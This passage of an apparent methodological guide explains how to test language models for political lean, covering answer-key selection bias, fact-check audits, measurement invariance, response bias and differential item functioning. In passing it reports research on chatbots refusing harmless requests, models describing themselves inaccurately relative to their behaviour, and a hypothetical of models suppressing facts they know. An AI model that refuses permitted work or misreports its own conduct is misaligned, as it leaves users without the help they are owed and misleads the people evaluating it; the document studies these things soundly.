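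Some of the agreement may also come from memorization. *Beyond Belief* (2026) compared 490 false claims from the archives of PolitiFact, Snopes and FactCheck.org with 466 credible news items. All three models tested rated the news as more credible than the false claims on every topic, but they were much worse at spotting newly invented misinformation, which they couldn't have seen before.

A high score against PolitiFact therefore shows that a model mostly agrees with PolitiFact, not that PolitiFact was right. If the model learned from PolitiFact's articles, its agreement isn't independent evidence that they are accurate. A model with a high score could also still be partisan, because its remaining errors could all hurt the same party.

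### How the choice of claims creates a lean

Fact-checkers have limited time, so they choose which claims to check, and the choice can produce a lean even if every verdict is correct. Suppose parties A and B each make 500 true and 500 false claims. Fact-checkers pick 90 false and 10 true claims from A, but 50 of each from B. A perfectly accurate model will reject 90% of A's claims in this sample and 50% of B's, even though half of each party's claims are false.

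Comparing accuracy instead of rejections doesn't solve the problem. Suppose another model has the same success rates as GPT-5.4 on true claims and on false claims, and those rates don't depend on which party makes the claim. It would judge about 88% of A's claims correctly and 78% of B's, only because A's sample contains more false claims, which this model is better at judging.

*Is Fact-Checking Politically Neutral?* (Chuai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studies what American fact-checkers select, using 35,014 statements that PolitiFact and Snopes checked between 2008 and 2023. About 27% of the statements named at least one Democratic or Republican politician. False statements had 88.1% higher odds than true ones of mainly mentioning Democrats, and 26.5% lower odds of mainly mentioning Republicans.

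This doesn't necessarily mean that fact-checkers are harder on Democrats, because a false statement about a Democrat is often an attack on that Democrat, and rejecting it helps the Democratic side. Chuai and colleagues therefore estimated which side each statement favoured. They counted a statement as pro-Republican if it mainly mentioned Democrats and used words associated with contempt, anger or disgust, and as pro-Democrat if it mainly mentioned Republicans and used such words. By this measure, the false statements leaned slightly pro-Republican and the true ones slightly pro-Democrat. Counting emotional words is a crude way to find out whom a statement helps. Still, a model that correctly rejected all the false statements could look anti-Democrat if the tester sorted them by who was mentioned, and anti-Republican if the tester sorted them by who benefited.

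Chuai and colleagues don't conclude that the fact-checkers were biased. People on the right may spread more false claims that go viral and need checking. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need a representative sample of all misinformation in circulation, which nobody has.

### The Just Facts audit

The research institute Just Facts tried to build a key that neither side could dispute. Its president, James Agresti, described the results in *Artificial Ignorance* (Issues & Insights, August 2026). Just Facts put 100 multiple-choice questions to paid versions of four chatbots. Each question targeted a falsehood common on the left or on the right, and a chatbot's score for each side was the percentage of that side's questions it answered correctly.

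| Chatbot | Correct on questions targeting right-wing falsehoods | Correct on questions targeting left-wing falsehoods |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 94% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91% | 81% |
| Grok 4.3 | 73% | 84% |

The chatbots' 74 wrong answers, together with the percentages, imply that 67 questions targeted left-wing falsehoods and 33 targeted right-wing ones. ChatGPT missed 17 of the 67 and 2 of the 33, the only gap that Just Facts found statistically significant. By a standard test, a gap that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time, but this is weaker evidence when four chatbots were tested, because any of them could have produced such a gap.

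The unequal numbers of questions also make raw error counts misleading. Grok missed 11 questions about left-wing falsehoods and 9 about right-wing ones, even though its error rate was higher on the right-wing ones.

Another auditor would probably accept much of the answer key. One question was whether the United States spends more per pupil than any other nation, as Trump had claimed. The answer was no, because it ranked fifth among 36 developed countries in 2020, which auditors of any political persuasion can check.

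Other questions have a correct answer only under a particular definition. Just Facts asked whether government funding per college student had risen since 2000, after inflation. The answer in the key was a 31% rise. According to Agresti, Elizabeth Warren and Bernie Sanders had claimed a fall because they counted state and local funding but not federal funding. A chatbot that answered "decreased" was wrong about the question as worded, but it may have confused the two measures rather than favoured the left. A question about child hunger had a similar weakness. The key's answer, based on US Department of Agriculture figures, was that poverty leaves a child hungry in under 1% of households with children on an average day. An anti-hunger campaigner could accept the figure and still object that a daily average hides families who run out of food at the end of each month.

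At least one answer in the key is open to challenge. Just Facts asked whether the total death rate in the main Pfizer and Moderna vaccine trials was higher among people who received the vaccine or the placebo. The rate was 13% higher in the vaccine group, but so few people died that the difference wasn't statistically significant. The key gave "About the same" as the correct answer. Claude answered "Vaccine", which Agresti called a falsehood from the right, but an auditor who took "higher" literally would have marked it correct. Claude later added that real-world evidence had reversed the trial result, and Agresti called this a falsehood from the left. Many public health researchers would probably defend that claim, or at least treat it as a disputed empirical question.

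Even with a perfect answer key, the choice of questions could skew the results. Just Facts chose the falsehoods and decided which side each belonged to, and the questions about left-wing falsehoods may have been harder. Many of the questions were already online in Just Facts' material, and Claude cited the institute three times, so some correct answers may have come from the institute that wrote the key.

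Just Facts fixed its analysis plan before testing and published its questions, answers and documentation, so critics can redo the scoring. The direction of its results also has some outside support. Forum AI, which developed *NewsBench*, found that biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left while Grok's mostly leaned right, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). But that finding concerns slant, and a slanted answer need not contain a false statement. The Just Facts audit is reasonable evidence that ChatGPT did worse on this set of left-wing falsehoods, but weak evidence about how often it repeats falsehoods from either side in general.

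### The same questions for an established fact-checker

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, deserves the same scrutiny. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. They marked answers to 22 questions by hand against their own published benchmark answers. None of the chatbots repeated the central misinformation on the more sensitive civic topics, but some gave outdated figures or presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

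Most auditors would accept an answer key on which rules apply in Scotland. They might be less willing to accept Full Fact's marks for "civic responsibility", which includes balance, on topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. As with Just Facts, one organisation wrote the questions, supplied the answers and did the marking, so the key isn't independent, though Full Fact's reputation may make it more credible. Full Fact wasn't trying to measure political lean, and would have struggled to with only 22 questions.

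In a separate exercise, Full Fact asked chatbots about claims its reporters were checking, just before it published the articles. The timing makes it less likely that a chatbot could copy the verdict. But the questions come from the fact-checkers' own workload, so any lean in their choice of claims also affects the test.

### Building a test that critics can check

It is safest to write the answer key before any model has answered. For each item, the tester should record the correct answer, the evidence for it, the definitions and dates it relies on, and what evidence would change it. Otherwise, the tester may be tempted to re-examine the key only when a result looks wrong.

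The next step is to choose items by a fixed rule from a defined pool, with equal numbers of true and false claims favouring each side. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots on 10 false claims and no true ones, so a chatbot that rejected everything would have got a perfect score. *Pareto Optimal Re-ranking* comes closer to balance, with 200 PolitiFact claims for each label except "True", which had only 165. But equal numbers of true and false claims overall can still leave most of the false ones on one side. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026), a study of how people respond to chatbot fact-checks, avoided this by giving each participant eight headlines balanced by both truth and political leaning. A tester should also check that the two sides' items are about equally difficult.

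Democrats and Republicans should then rate which side would benefit if people believed each claim. They don't need to agree on whether the claim is true, but if they disagree about whom it helps, the tester should leave it out of the main comparison and report it separately.

Finally, the tester should repeat the analysis with a rival key, preferably from a source that the other side trusts, and list every item on which the two keys differ. It also helps to calculate how much the keys could disagree before the result changed. In the Just Facts audit, a rival key would have to mark 13 of ChatGPT's 17 wrong answers about left-wing falsehoods as correct to close the gap between the two sides, but only three to make the gap statistically insignificant.

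## Checking that scores mean the same thing across models, people and languages

Two scores may not be comparable even when testers agree on an answer key. A model might score further left in French than in English because its positions differ, or because the French translations are easier to agree with. The same uncertainty arises when a tester ranks several models or compares a model's score with the average voter's. Psychometricians address it by specifying how answers depend on the trait being measured, here political leaning, and then checking whether that relationship is the same in every group.

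### An equation for a single answer

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, use the standard equation for one item:

x = intercept + loading × trait + error

Here x is the answer, such as a 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. If zero on the trait stands for an average respondent, the intercept is that respondent's expected answer. The loading is how much the answer rises when the trait rises by one unit. The error covers everything else that affects the answer, including chance.

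Suppose, with invented numbers, that the trait is economic leftness and the item is "The government should do more to provide for everyone". In English the intercept is 3.0 and the loading is 0.8, so a model one unit to the left of average answers 3.8. If the Spanish translation sounds milder, its intercept might be 3.4, and the same model would answer 4.2. A tester would see a leftward shift of 0.4 even though the model's position had not changed. If the Spanish wording were vague instead, the loading might fall to 0.1, and left-wing and right-wing models would give nearly the same answer.

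Measurement invariance rules out both problems. Formally, it requires that F(x | trait, group) = F(x | trait), where F is the distribution of answers x. Left-wing and right-wing models can still answer differently, but once we know a model's position, knowing the language of the test must not help us predict its answers.

Sühr and colleagues argue that nobody should assume scores mean the same thing even across two language models, because developers fine-tune them on different data. Their example is MMLU, a knowledge benchmark with 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Extra training on law would raise a model's overall score without making it more generally intelligent. Similarly, a developer could train a model to give moderate answers to well-known political questionnaires without changing how it writes about politics.

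### Three levels of invariance

Analysts usually test invariance with multi-group confirmatory factor analysis. They fit the equation to all the groups at once, then force more of its parameters to be equal across groups at each step and check whether the fit becomes clearly worse. The steps correspond to three levels of invariance, each permitting more comparisons than the one before.

*Configural invariance* means that the test has the same structure in every group. For example, the economic statements would measure one trait and the social statements another, in both French and English. Without it, scores from the two groups describe different things, and *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method*, a study of a depression questionnaire, concludes that analysts can't compare them at all. If the test has only configural invariance, analysts can compare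 its structure across groups but not the scores.

*Metric invariance* adds equal loadings. *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries*, a study of European survey data, explains that a one-unit difference in the trait then means the same thing in each group, so researchers can compare how the trait relates to other variables. They could ask, for instance, whether leftness rises with model size as steeply in French as in English. They still couldn't say in which language the models lean further left, because the intercepts might differ.

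*Scalar invariance* also requires equal intercepts, and it is the level that permits comparisons of averages. Claims such as "this model leans further left in French" or "this model is to the left of the average voter" depend on it.

Political scales can fail at this last step even when all respondents are people. *Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales* (2026) tested questions about authoritarian attitudes on several datasets and found that the loadings were generally equal across racial groups but the intercepts were not. Two groups with different average scores may therefore be equally authoritarian.

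### Personality questionnaires given to models

Most of the direct tests on language models have used personality questionnaires, because psychologists know in detail how people answer them. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, gave two of these questionnaires to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. The models often agreed with opposite statements, such as that they were extraverted and introverted. The researchers measured this by reversing the scores of items worded against each trait and comparing them with the scores of the other items. On a five-point scale, the gap averages about zero in people, but it was 0.6 points for GPT-4 and 1.5 for the other two models. GPT-4's gap was still within the human range, though larger than that of 89% of people.

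The other questionnaire has 60 items, and people's answers to them sort into five groups, one for each of the "Big Five" personality traits. Factor analysis needs respondents who differ, but each model gave nearly the same answers every time. The researchers therefore told each model to play 100 different characters, such as a vegan who works in marketing. The five groups did not appear in any model's answers. On a common index of fit, where 0.95 or more is acceptable, the five-trait structure scored between 0.24 and 0.58 for the models. It scored 0.71 for human answers to a similar questionnaire, so it fits people imperfectly too, but it fit the models much worse.

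The questionnaire therefore failed at the level of structure, so there was no point in comparing loadings and intercepts. A tester who looked only at reliability would have missed this. Cronbach's alpha, the usual statistic for reliability, measures how strongly the items in a scale rise and fall together. Values above 0.7 normally count as acceptable, and the models scored between 0.70 and 0.94.

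Models pass some of these tests. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) compared questionnaire answers that a language model generated for simulated men and women. The fit index was 0.954 when both groups had the same structure, 0.953 when their loadings were also equal, and 0.932 when their intercepts were equal too. The simulated groups were thus comparable in structure and loadings, with limited support for equal intercepts. But because both groups were simulated, the result doesn't show that a model's scores are comparable with those of real people or other models.

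### Separating a lean from a habit of agreeing

By 2026 researchers could test far more models. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, treated 56 models as 56 respondents and described each answer with a slightly different equation:

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + error

In this equation, m is the midpoint of the scale and θ is the respondent's trait, measured on the same scale. The *response bias* b is a tendency to answer high or low whatever the item says. The number k is +1 for a *forward-keyed* item, where agreement indicates more of the trait, and −1 for a *reverse-keyed* item, where agreement indicates less. For neuroticism, "I worry about things" is forward-keyed and "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed. Each respondent has its own b, which acts as an intercept, so two models with different values of b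 fail the equal-intercepts condition.

A respondent's average answer is θ + b on the forward-keyed items and 2m − θ + b on the reverse-keyed ones, where θ is the trait, b is the bias and m is the midpoint of the scale. The trait moves the two averages in opposite directions, while the bias moves them in the same direction. Half the difference between the averages (forward minus reverse) plus m gives θ, and half their sum minus m gives b.

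Meyer and colleagues applied this to a 300-item Big Five questionnaire that 20,993 people had also answered. People who scored high on a trait's forward-keyed items tended to score low on its reverse-keyed ones, with correlations between −0.69 and −0.82. Among the models the correlations were positive, from 0.61 to 0.81, so models that agreed more with "I worry about things" also tended to agree more with "I keep my cool".

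If ρ is this correlation, the share of the variation between respondents that comes from response bias is (1 + ρ)/2. For neuroticism, ρ was 0.68 among models and −0.82 among people, which gives shares of 84% and 9%. Across the five traits, response bias explained 81% to 90% of the variation between models and 9% to 16% of the variation between people.

Weak models account for only part of this. Five models each answered every item with the same number, but the correlations stayed positive without them. The open models had between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters, and their bias shrank only slightly with size. The ten proprietary models, which included versions of Claude and GPT-5.4, were less biased than the open ones but generally more biased than people. Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is also a poor explanation, because some models were biased towards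 disagreeing.

The bias also explains why unreliable scales can look reliable. Meyer and colleagues added 24 scales and tasks about risk-taking, some of which had no reverse-keyed items. On scales worded almost entirely in one direction, the models' alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96. On balanced scales, the items were barely correlated. The correlation between the share of reverse-keyed items and the apparent consistency of the answers was −0.95.

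Meyer and colleagues tested only personality and risk scales, so applying their result to political tests is an inference, though a plausible one because many political questionnaires use the same agree-or-disagree format. But the figure of 81% to 90% describes differences between models, not the content of any one model's answers. If every model had the same strong political lean, that lean would add nothing to the differences between them, and even a small response bias could account for nearly all of the variation. Models may be close to this uniform in their politics. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave a Swiss voting-advice questionnaire to 66 models and found that they differed less on the main left–right dimension than members of parliament did within four of the six major parties. The shared lean could therefore be real even if much of the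 ranking of models reflects their answering habits.

An invented example shows how the correction would work on a political test. A model rates left-coded and right-coded statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), so the midpoint is 3. It gives the left-coded statements a mean rating of 3.8 and the right-coded ones a mean of 3.2.

- Left lean: (3.8 − 3.2) / 2 = 0.3
- Agreement bias: (3.8 + 3.2) / 2 − 3 = 0.5

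A tester who used only the left-coded statements would report a left lean of 0.8, more than twice the corrected figure, while one who used only the right-coded statements would report a right lean of 0.2. The score Faulborn and colleagues used already includes this correction.

The correction assumes that the two sets of statements are equally easy to agree with. If the left-coded statements were mild ("Schools need enough money") and the right-coded ones extreme ("Abolish all taxes"), a centrist model would agree more with the left-coded set, and half the difference in agreement would wrongly show a left lean. Using the same number of statements on each side doesn't prevent this.

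Barmettler also found what looks like a response bias in a political setting, after giving leading models the official summaries of 48 Swiss referendums held between 2021 and 2026 and asking them to vote yes or no. In German, Grok 4.20 voted no on 94% of them and Mistral Large on 83%. Grok rejected 91% of the proposals where yes was the progressive answer and 94% of those where yes was the conservative answer. Mistral rejected 78% and 88%, respectively, and neither model's difference was statistically significant.

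Barmettler calls this aversion to change. It could also be a habit of answering "no". Reversing the questions so that a yes vote kept the law as it was would distinguish the two explanations. Either way, the tendency lowers a model's agreement with left-wing parties, which recommend change more often than other Swiss parties do.

### The same test in several languages

If a translation raised every model's score by the same amount, their ranking would stay the same. A changed ranking means that the language affects some models more than others, which matters more than a uniform shift to a buyer or regulator who wants to know which model leans least.

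Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave the Political Compass test to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral Large four times each in English, Spanish and French. Switching from English to Spanish or French reversed the order of the two models' scores in four or five of the ten possible pairs, depending on the language and the axis. On the economic axis, Mistral Large was the least left-wing model in English and the most left-wing in Spanish.

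Some of the reversals mean little because the models were nearly tied. GPT-4o and Mistral Large, for example, were only 0.064 points apart on the English social axis. The direction of the models' economic lean was also more stable than their ranking, since all five were left-wing in all three languages. GPT-3.5, the oldest model, shifted the most, with an economic score of −5.65 in English and −0.87 in French.

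Levy Yeyati and colleagues compared scores without estimating loadings and intercepts, which would require far more than five models. They acknowledge that this is not a full latent-variable test of invariance. Their results therefore can't show whether a model expresses different positions in French or only responds differently to the French questionnaire.

The researchers tested some of the possible causes. The official translations might have changed the meaning of the statements, so they made new ones with the translation program DeepL. Of the 13 language shifts that had not depended on a handful of statements, 12 remained. Paraphrasing the questionnaire made more difference. GPT-3.5 had scored 2.1 points further right in Spanish than in English on the economic axis, but this gap disappeared when both versions were paraphrased. A different political test also produced language differences,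 but not the same ones. It's therefore fairly safe to say that scores vary with language, but not that a particular model "leans right in Spanish". Finding out which statements are responsible requires testing them individually.

Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They used 239 statements from European voting-advice tools in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. Of 15 models, they analysed the six whose answers were most consistent when the wording changed. They found no significant overall difference between English and any of the other four languages, and only a few differences on particular issues. For example, the models supported environmental protection more strongly in German, Spanish and Italian than in English.

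Weeber and colleagues then trained two of the models to be more left-wing or more right-wing, using only English text from party manifestos. The models' answers moved by almost the same amount in all five languages. If a model's political leaning were separate in each language, English training should have changed mainly its English answers.

The two studies disagree partly because Weeber and colleagues excluded the models most likely to give erratic answers. But the difference in models can't explain all of the disagreement, because a version of GPT-3.5 passed their screening and also shifted the most on the Political Compass. The choice of questionnaire probably matters too. Finding no significant differences also doesn't prove that there are none, especially on issues with few statements, such as restrictions on migration, which only 16 of the 239 statements concerned.

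Barmettler's referendums suggest that the effect of language depends heavily on the model. GPT-5.4 voted the same way in German, French, Italian and Romansh on 98% of the proposals, while Mistral Large did so on only 50%. Llama 4 Maverick voted yes on 94% of the proposals in Italian but on 54% to 65% in the other languages. Accepting nearly everything in one language probably reflects a shift in the model's intercept in the measurement equation rather than a change in its ideology. Mistral's share of yes votes rose from 17% in German to 82% in Romansh, but it refused to answer 42% of the Romansh questions, so that comparison is less reliable.

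Rankings can also look more stable than they are. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) tested cultural values by asking models to choose between two defensible courses of action. Eleven models answered in both English and Russian. Their scores shifted between the languages, but their rank orders were significantly closer than chance, although some pairs of models could still have swapped places. The benchmark always showed the two options in the same order. In 129 of the 141 items where the researchers could classify the options automatically, the answer that raised the score came second. A model with a fixed preference for second options would therefore keep a high rank in both languages. An earlier pilot had found no substantial effect of order, but the records don't show how many models or items it covered.

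### How strict the test should be

Survey researchers disagree about whether comparisons between groups need full invariance. Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023) argue in *Non-invariance?* that failed tests often don't show whether people in different countries understand the questions differently. They attribute the failures to the arithmetic of scales with fixed ends. On a scale from 1 to 5, people can differ in both directions if their country's average is 3, but if the average is 4.8, almost everyone has answered 5 and the items have little variation to share. The estimated loadings will then differ between the two countries even if everyone reads the questions in the same way.

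Welzel and colleagues would judge a scale partly by whether its scores relate to other things as theory predicts. Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023) replied in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* that several of the group's key arguments were conceptually and statistically incorrect. They objected that checking scores against outside variables already assumes the scores are comparable, and gave two examples in which violations of invariance substantially distorted the conclusions. Welzel and colleagues answered in *Against the Mainstream* that they had a mathematical proof of the arithmetic effect as well as an empirical illustration.

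Welzel also has a stake in the outcome. According to Didenko and colleagues, he created a widely used index of "emancipative values", and a later analysis found that most of it is not comparable across countries.

The arithmetic point applies to language models, because a model that strongly agrees with almost every left-coded statement has reached the end of the scale. But this only partly justifies comparing models' scores. If two models both answer 5 to every statement, the test can't show which leans further left, even if they interpret the statements the same way.

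How much invariance a tester needs depends on the claim. Suppose a model scores 2 points left of centre in English and 2.3 in French, and differences between the questionnaires could plausibly move a score by 0.5. The tester can say that the model leans left in both languages, but not that it leans further left in French. Requiring exactly equal intercepts would needlessly rule out the first conclusion, while ignoring intercepts would allow the second.

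### Comparable scores can still be wrong

A questionnaire can have a sound structure and still predict behaviour poorly. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 items about things that chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. The models' answers formed five traits, which reappeared when Contreras split the data in half or left out any one developer's models, with one partial exception. But the models' self-descriptions barely matched people's ratings of their replies (average correlation 0.09), and only wordiness showed a moderate match. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

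Political questionnaires may have the same weakness. In Barmettler's study, a model's position on the voting-advice questionnaire did not predict whether its referendum votes were closer to the left or the right. The study covered only eight models, however, so it could easily have missed a moderate link.

Invariance also can't show that an answer key is right. Suppose the key to a quiz about a war follows one government's account of every disputed event. The quiz would measure agreement with that government, and it could do so with the same structure, loadings and intercepts in English, Spanish and French. It would then pass every test in this section.

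## Testing individual items for differential functioning

A questionnaire can fail an invariance check because of a few badly translated or politically sensitive statements. To find them, analysts test each item for differential item functioning (DIF) between groups matched on the trait being measured. They choose the groups, pick some items as anchors, match the respondents, test the other items, correct for the number of tests, and review the flagged items.

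### Groups of models and sides of items

Differential item functioning (DIF) analysis compares groups of respondents, and a single chatbot doesn't provide two groups to compare. Political skew, by contrast, usually concerns the side of an item, meaning the party, country or group that benefits if people accept the statement.

A tester can adapt the method by labeling each item with the side its correct answer helps, then comparing two groups of respondents, such as models from two countries or the same models in two languages. Suppose American and Chinese models take a factual quiz about a trade dispute, in which half the correct answers help the American case and half help the Chinese case. The two groups differ in lean if the Chinese models do worse than equally knowledgeable American models on the items that help the American case, and better on the items that help the Chinese case. If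 the flagged items don't show this pattern, something else is more likely to be the cause, such as a difference in training data.

Testing an item for differential functioning requires hundreds or even thousands of respondents per group, according to *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (Maeda and Lu, 2025), a study of about 42,000 school test items. A tester comparing two AI companies may have only one or two dozen models from each.

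### Choosing anchor items

Matching respondents fairly requires some items that are free of DIF, which analysts call anchors. But analysts can identify these items only by comparing respondents who are already matched. Strobl, Kopf and colleagues (2021) point out in *Anchor Point Selection* that analysts working with real data can't check whether their choice of anchors worked. They therefore rely on assumptions. Some methods assume that DIF in one direction cancels out DIF in the other, and many assume that most items have no DIF.

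The problem is mathematical, so collecting more data doesn't solve it. Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *DIF Statistical Inference Without Knowing Anchoring Items*, write the log-odds of a correct answer to item j as:

log-odds = a_j θ + d_j + γ_j x

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of a correct answer to the chance of a wrong one, so they are 0 at 50% and about 1.1 at 75%. θ is the respondent's ability, a_j is how sharply the item separates able respondents from less able ones, and d_j is how easy the item is. The group label x is 0 for the reference group and 1 for the focal group, so γ_j is the item's DIF. Let β be the focal group's average ability, with the reference group's average set to 0. If we add any number c to β and subtract a_j c from every γ_j, the equation predicts exactly the same answers. A gap between the groups can therefore count as a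 difference in ability or as DIF until the analyst assumes that at least one item is free of DIF.

Suppose two groups of models are equally able, but six of the ten items on a quiz are harder for one of them, the focal group, by one unit of log-odds because the correct answers embarrass its home government. The other four items are fair. The same data would arise if the focal group were less able by one unit, the six items were fair and the other four were easier for it by one unit. An analyst who assumes that most items are free of differential functioning will choose the second explanation and flag the four fair items.

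Many analysts refine their anchors by starting with the whole test, removing the items that look worst, matching the respondents again and repeating. This still assumes that most items are sound. Zwick (2012), in *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures*, found that refinement helps when DIF runs mainly in one direction, but that when DIF is balanced, refinement can make it harder to detect. Zwick recommends refinement if nothing is known about the likely pattern. But on a political quiz with equal numbers of items for each side, the tester can expect a lean to raise a model's score on one half and lower it on the other, so the full total may be a better measure of knowledge than a refined one. These effects cancel only approximately, especially if one side's items are much harder.

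Non-political questions, such as ones about geology, can also serve as anchors. They are unlikely to have a political side, but they work only if general knowledge predicts political knowledge equally well in both groups. If one group's training data contained less political news, its models would do worse on the political items without leaning either way.

A large study of translated tests shows how much the results depend on the anchors. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (November 2026), Dhar, Peng and Søgaard gave 102 models 250 maths problems in 11 languages, and 103 models 400 multiple-choice questions from several subjects in seven languages. All the models were open and had fewer than 20 billion parameters. The groups were the language versions, so the same models appeared in every group. As anchors, they chose the quarter of the items whose difficulty ranking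 changed least between languages. They used these to adjust for some languages being harder for models overall, then compared the other items with their English versions.

On average, 48.3% of the 187 maths problems tested were significantly harder or easier in translation than in English, ranging from 34% in the least affected language to 63% in Swahili and Telugu. For the multiple-choice questions, the average was 31.8%, with Swahili again the highest at 69%. Since the maths problems have no political side, a tester who found differential functioning in half the items of a translated political quiz couldn't assume that politics was the cause.

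The exact percentages are less certain because the anchors came from the same data as the results. An item's ranking depends on the other items, so if translation made most of them harder by a similar amount, their rankings would barely move. The adjustment would then treat the change as a property of the language, and the items that translation hadn't affected would look unusually easy. Dhar and colleagues also found that different measures of stability can disagree. The order of difficulty was more consistent across languages in science and medicine than in other subjects, but science and technology questions had the largest share of flagged items (45.1%) and humanities questions the smallest (23.5%).

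### Matching respondents

After choosing the anchors, the analyst can match respondents on their total score or on an ability estimate from *item response theory*, a family of equations for the probability of each answer. In the simplest equation, the log-odds of a correct answer equal the respondent's ability minus the item's difficulty. Whichever score the analyst uses for matching must measure the same thing as the item being tested.

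*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, October 2026) audits HarmBench, a safety benchmark that sends models harmful requests, which a model passes by refusing. The researchers compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 from Anthropic on 398 requests. After sorting the models into three bands by their overall tendency to refuse, they found 13 requests on which the two companies' models still differed within bands.

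HarmBench contains direct requests for harmful help, similar requests embedded in longer scenarios, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. When the researchers matched models separately on each type of request, only one of the 13 flags remained. A second method, based on logistic regression, showed a similar drop, from 17 flags to two.

A total that mixes two tendencies can produce such flags. In an invented example, one company's models refuse 90% of direct requests and 50% of copyright requests, while another's refuse 50% and 90%. With equal numbers of each request, both companies' models refuse 70% overall, so an analyst would treat them as equally inclined to refuse. Every request would then seem to favour one company or the other, even though the items may work identically for both once the two tendencies are measured separately. A political quiz whose total mixes economics with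 foreign policy could produce false flags in the same way.

Narrower matching can hide real differences. The score for copyright requests comes from the same requests that the analyst then tests, so if one company's models really were more willing to reproduce protected text, much of that difference would count as "ability" and disappear from the DIF results. Stewart and colleagues therefore don't conclude that the companies' models behave alike. A tester who matches models on a score from foreign-policy questions alone could likewise miss a lean that affects all of those questions. It is safest to report results under both broad and narrow matching.

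The same audit shows that two groups of models can differ widely in score without any request being flagged. Closed models, which users can reach only through a company's service, averaged 0.776, while open models averaged 0.507. After matching, no request showed significant DIF between the two groups.

### Testing each item

The most common test is the Mantel-Haenszel procedure, which compares the groups' odds of a correct answer within each ability band and then combines the results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reference group and a focal group each contain 120 models, with 40 in each of three bands. They answer one factual question as follows:

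| Ability band | Reference group: correct | Reference group: wrong | Focal group: correct | Focal group: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | 20 | 12 | 28 |
| Middle | 30 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| High | 36 | 4 | 30 | 10 |

In each band, the analyst multiplies the number of correct answers in the reference group by the number of wrong answers in the focal group. This gives 560, 600 and 360, or 1,520 in total. The opposite products, correct answers in the focal group times wrong answers in the reference group, are 240, 200 and 120, or 560 in total. Normally the analyst would divide each product by the number of respondents in its band before adding, but here every band has 80 respondents, so it makes no difference. The *common odds ratio*, α, is:

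α = 1,520 / 560 = 2.71

The odds of a correct answer are thus about 2.7 times as high in the reference group as among equally able models in the focal group. The test maker ETS converts this ratio to a scale called MH D-DIF, on which zero means no difference and a negative value means that the item favours the reference group:

MH D-DIF = −2.35 × ln(α) = −2.35 × 0.998 = −2.35

Maeda and Lu give the three size classes that analysts use with this scale. They ignore the sign, because DIF can favour either group:

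- **A, negligible:** the value is below 1 or not significantly different from zero.
- **B, intermediate:** the value is at least 1 and significantly different from zero, but is below 1.5 or not significantly greater than 1.
- **C, large:** the value is at least 1.5 and significantly greater than 1.

The example's value of 2.35 has a standard error of about 0.70, so it is 1.93 standard errors above 1. A one-sided test at the 5% level requires 1.64, which puts the item in class C. The item would fall into class B under a two-sided test, which requires 1.96. The classification therefore depends on the choice of test, even with 240 models and a gap of 20 percentage points. Zwick found that the rule for class C often misses DIF even in large samples, so the absence of a flag is weak evidence that an item is fair.

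The flag also doesn't show which group is right. If the answer key were wrong and the analyst reversed it, the odds ratio would become 560/1,520 and the MH D-DIF would become +2.35. The item would be just as suspicious, but the reference group would now seem to be at a disadvantage. If the key is correct, the focal group might be rejecting a claim that hurts its favoured side, or it might have seen less about the subject in training or read an ambiguous word differently. The reference group could also be answering correctly because the truth suits its side.

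The Mantel-Haenszel procedure works best when the gap runs in the same direction in every band. If focal models did better than reference models in the low band and worse in the high band, the differences could cancel. Logistic regression can detect this pattern. *Child development with the D-score*, a guide to measuring children's progress, uses it to check items such as climbing stairs, which may be harder for equally capable children who have had no stairs to practise on. For a political quiz the equation would be:

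log-odds of a correct answer = β0 + β1 × ability + β2 × group + β3 × ability × group

The group variable is 0 for reference models and 1 for focal models. If β2 differs from zero and β3 doesn't, one group has the same advantage at every level of ability, which analysts call *uniform DIF*. If β3 differs from zero, the advantage changes with ability, which is *non-uniform DIF*. In the worked example, β2 would be about −1.0 with the ability bands as the matching variable and no β3 term. This matches the earlier result of 2.71, whose natural logarithm is about 1.0.

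Non-uniform DIF could be politically interesting. For instance, weak models from two countries might do equally badly on questions about a border dispute, while strong models from one country might encode the facts but have learned not to state them. The gap between the two countries' models would then widen with ability.

### Correcting for many tests

A tester who checks 100 fair items at the 5% level should expect about five false flags. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning*, a study from the American testing organisation ACT, warns that if only about 5% of a test's items are flagged, many of the flags may be false. A stricter threshold would produce fewer false flags but miss more items with real differential functioning.

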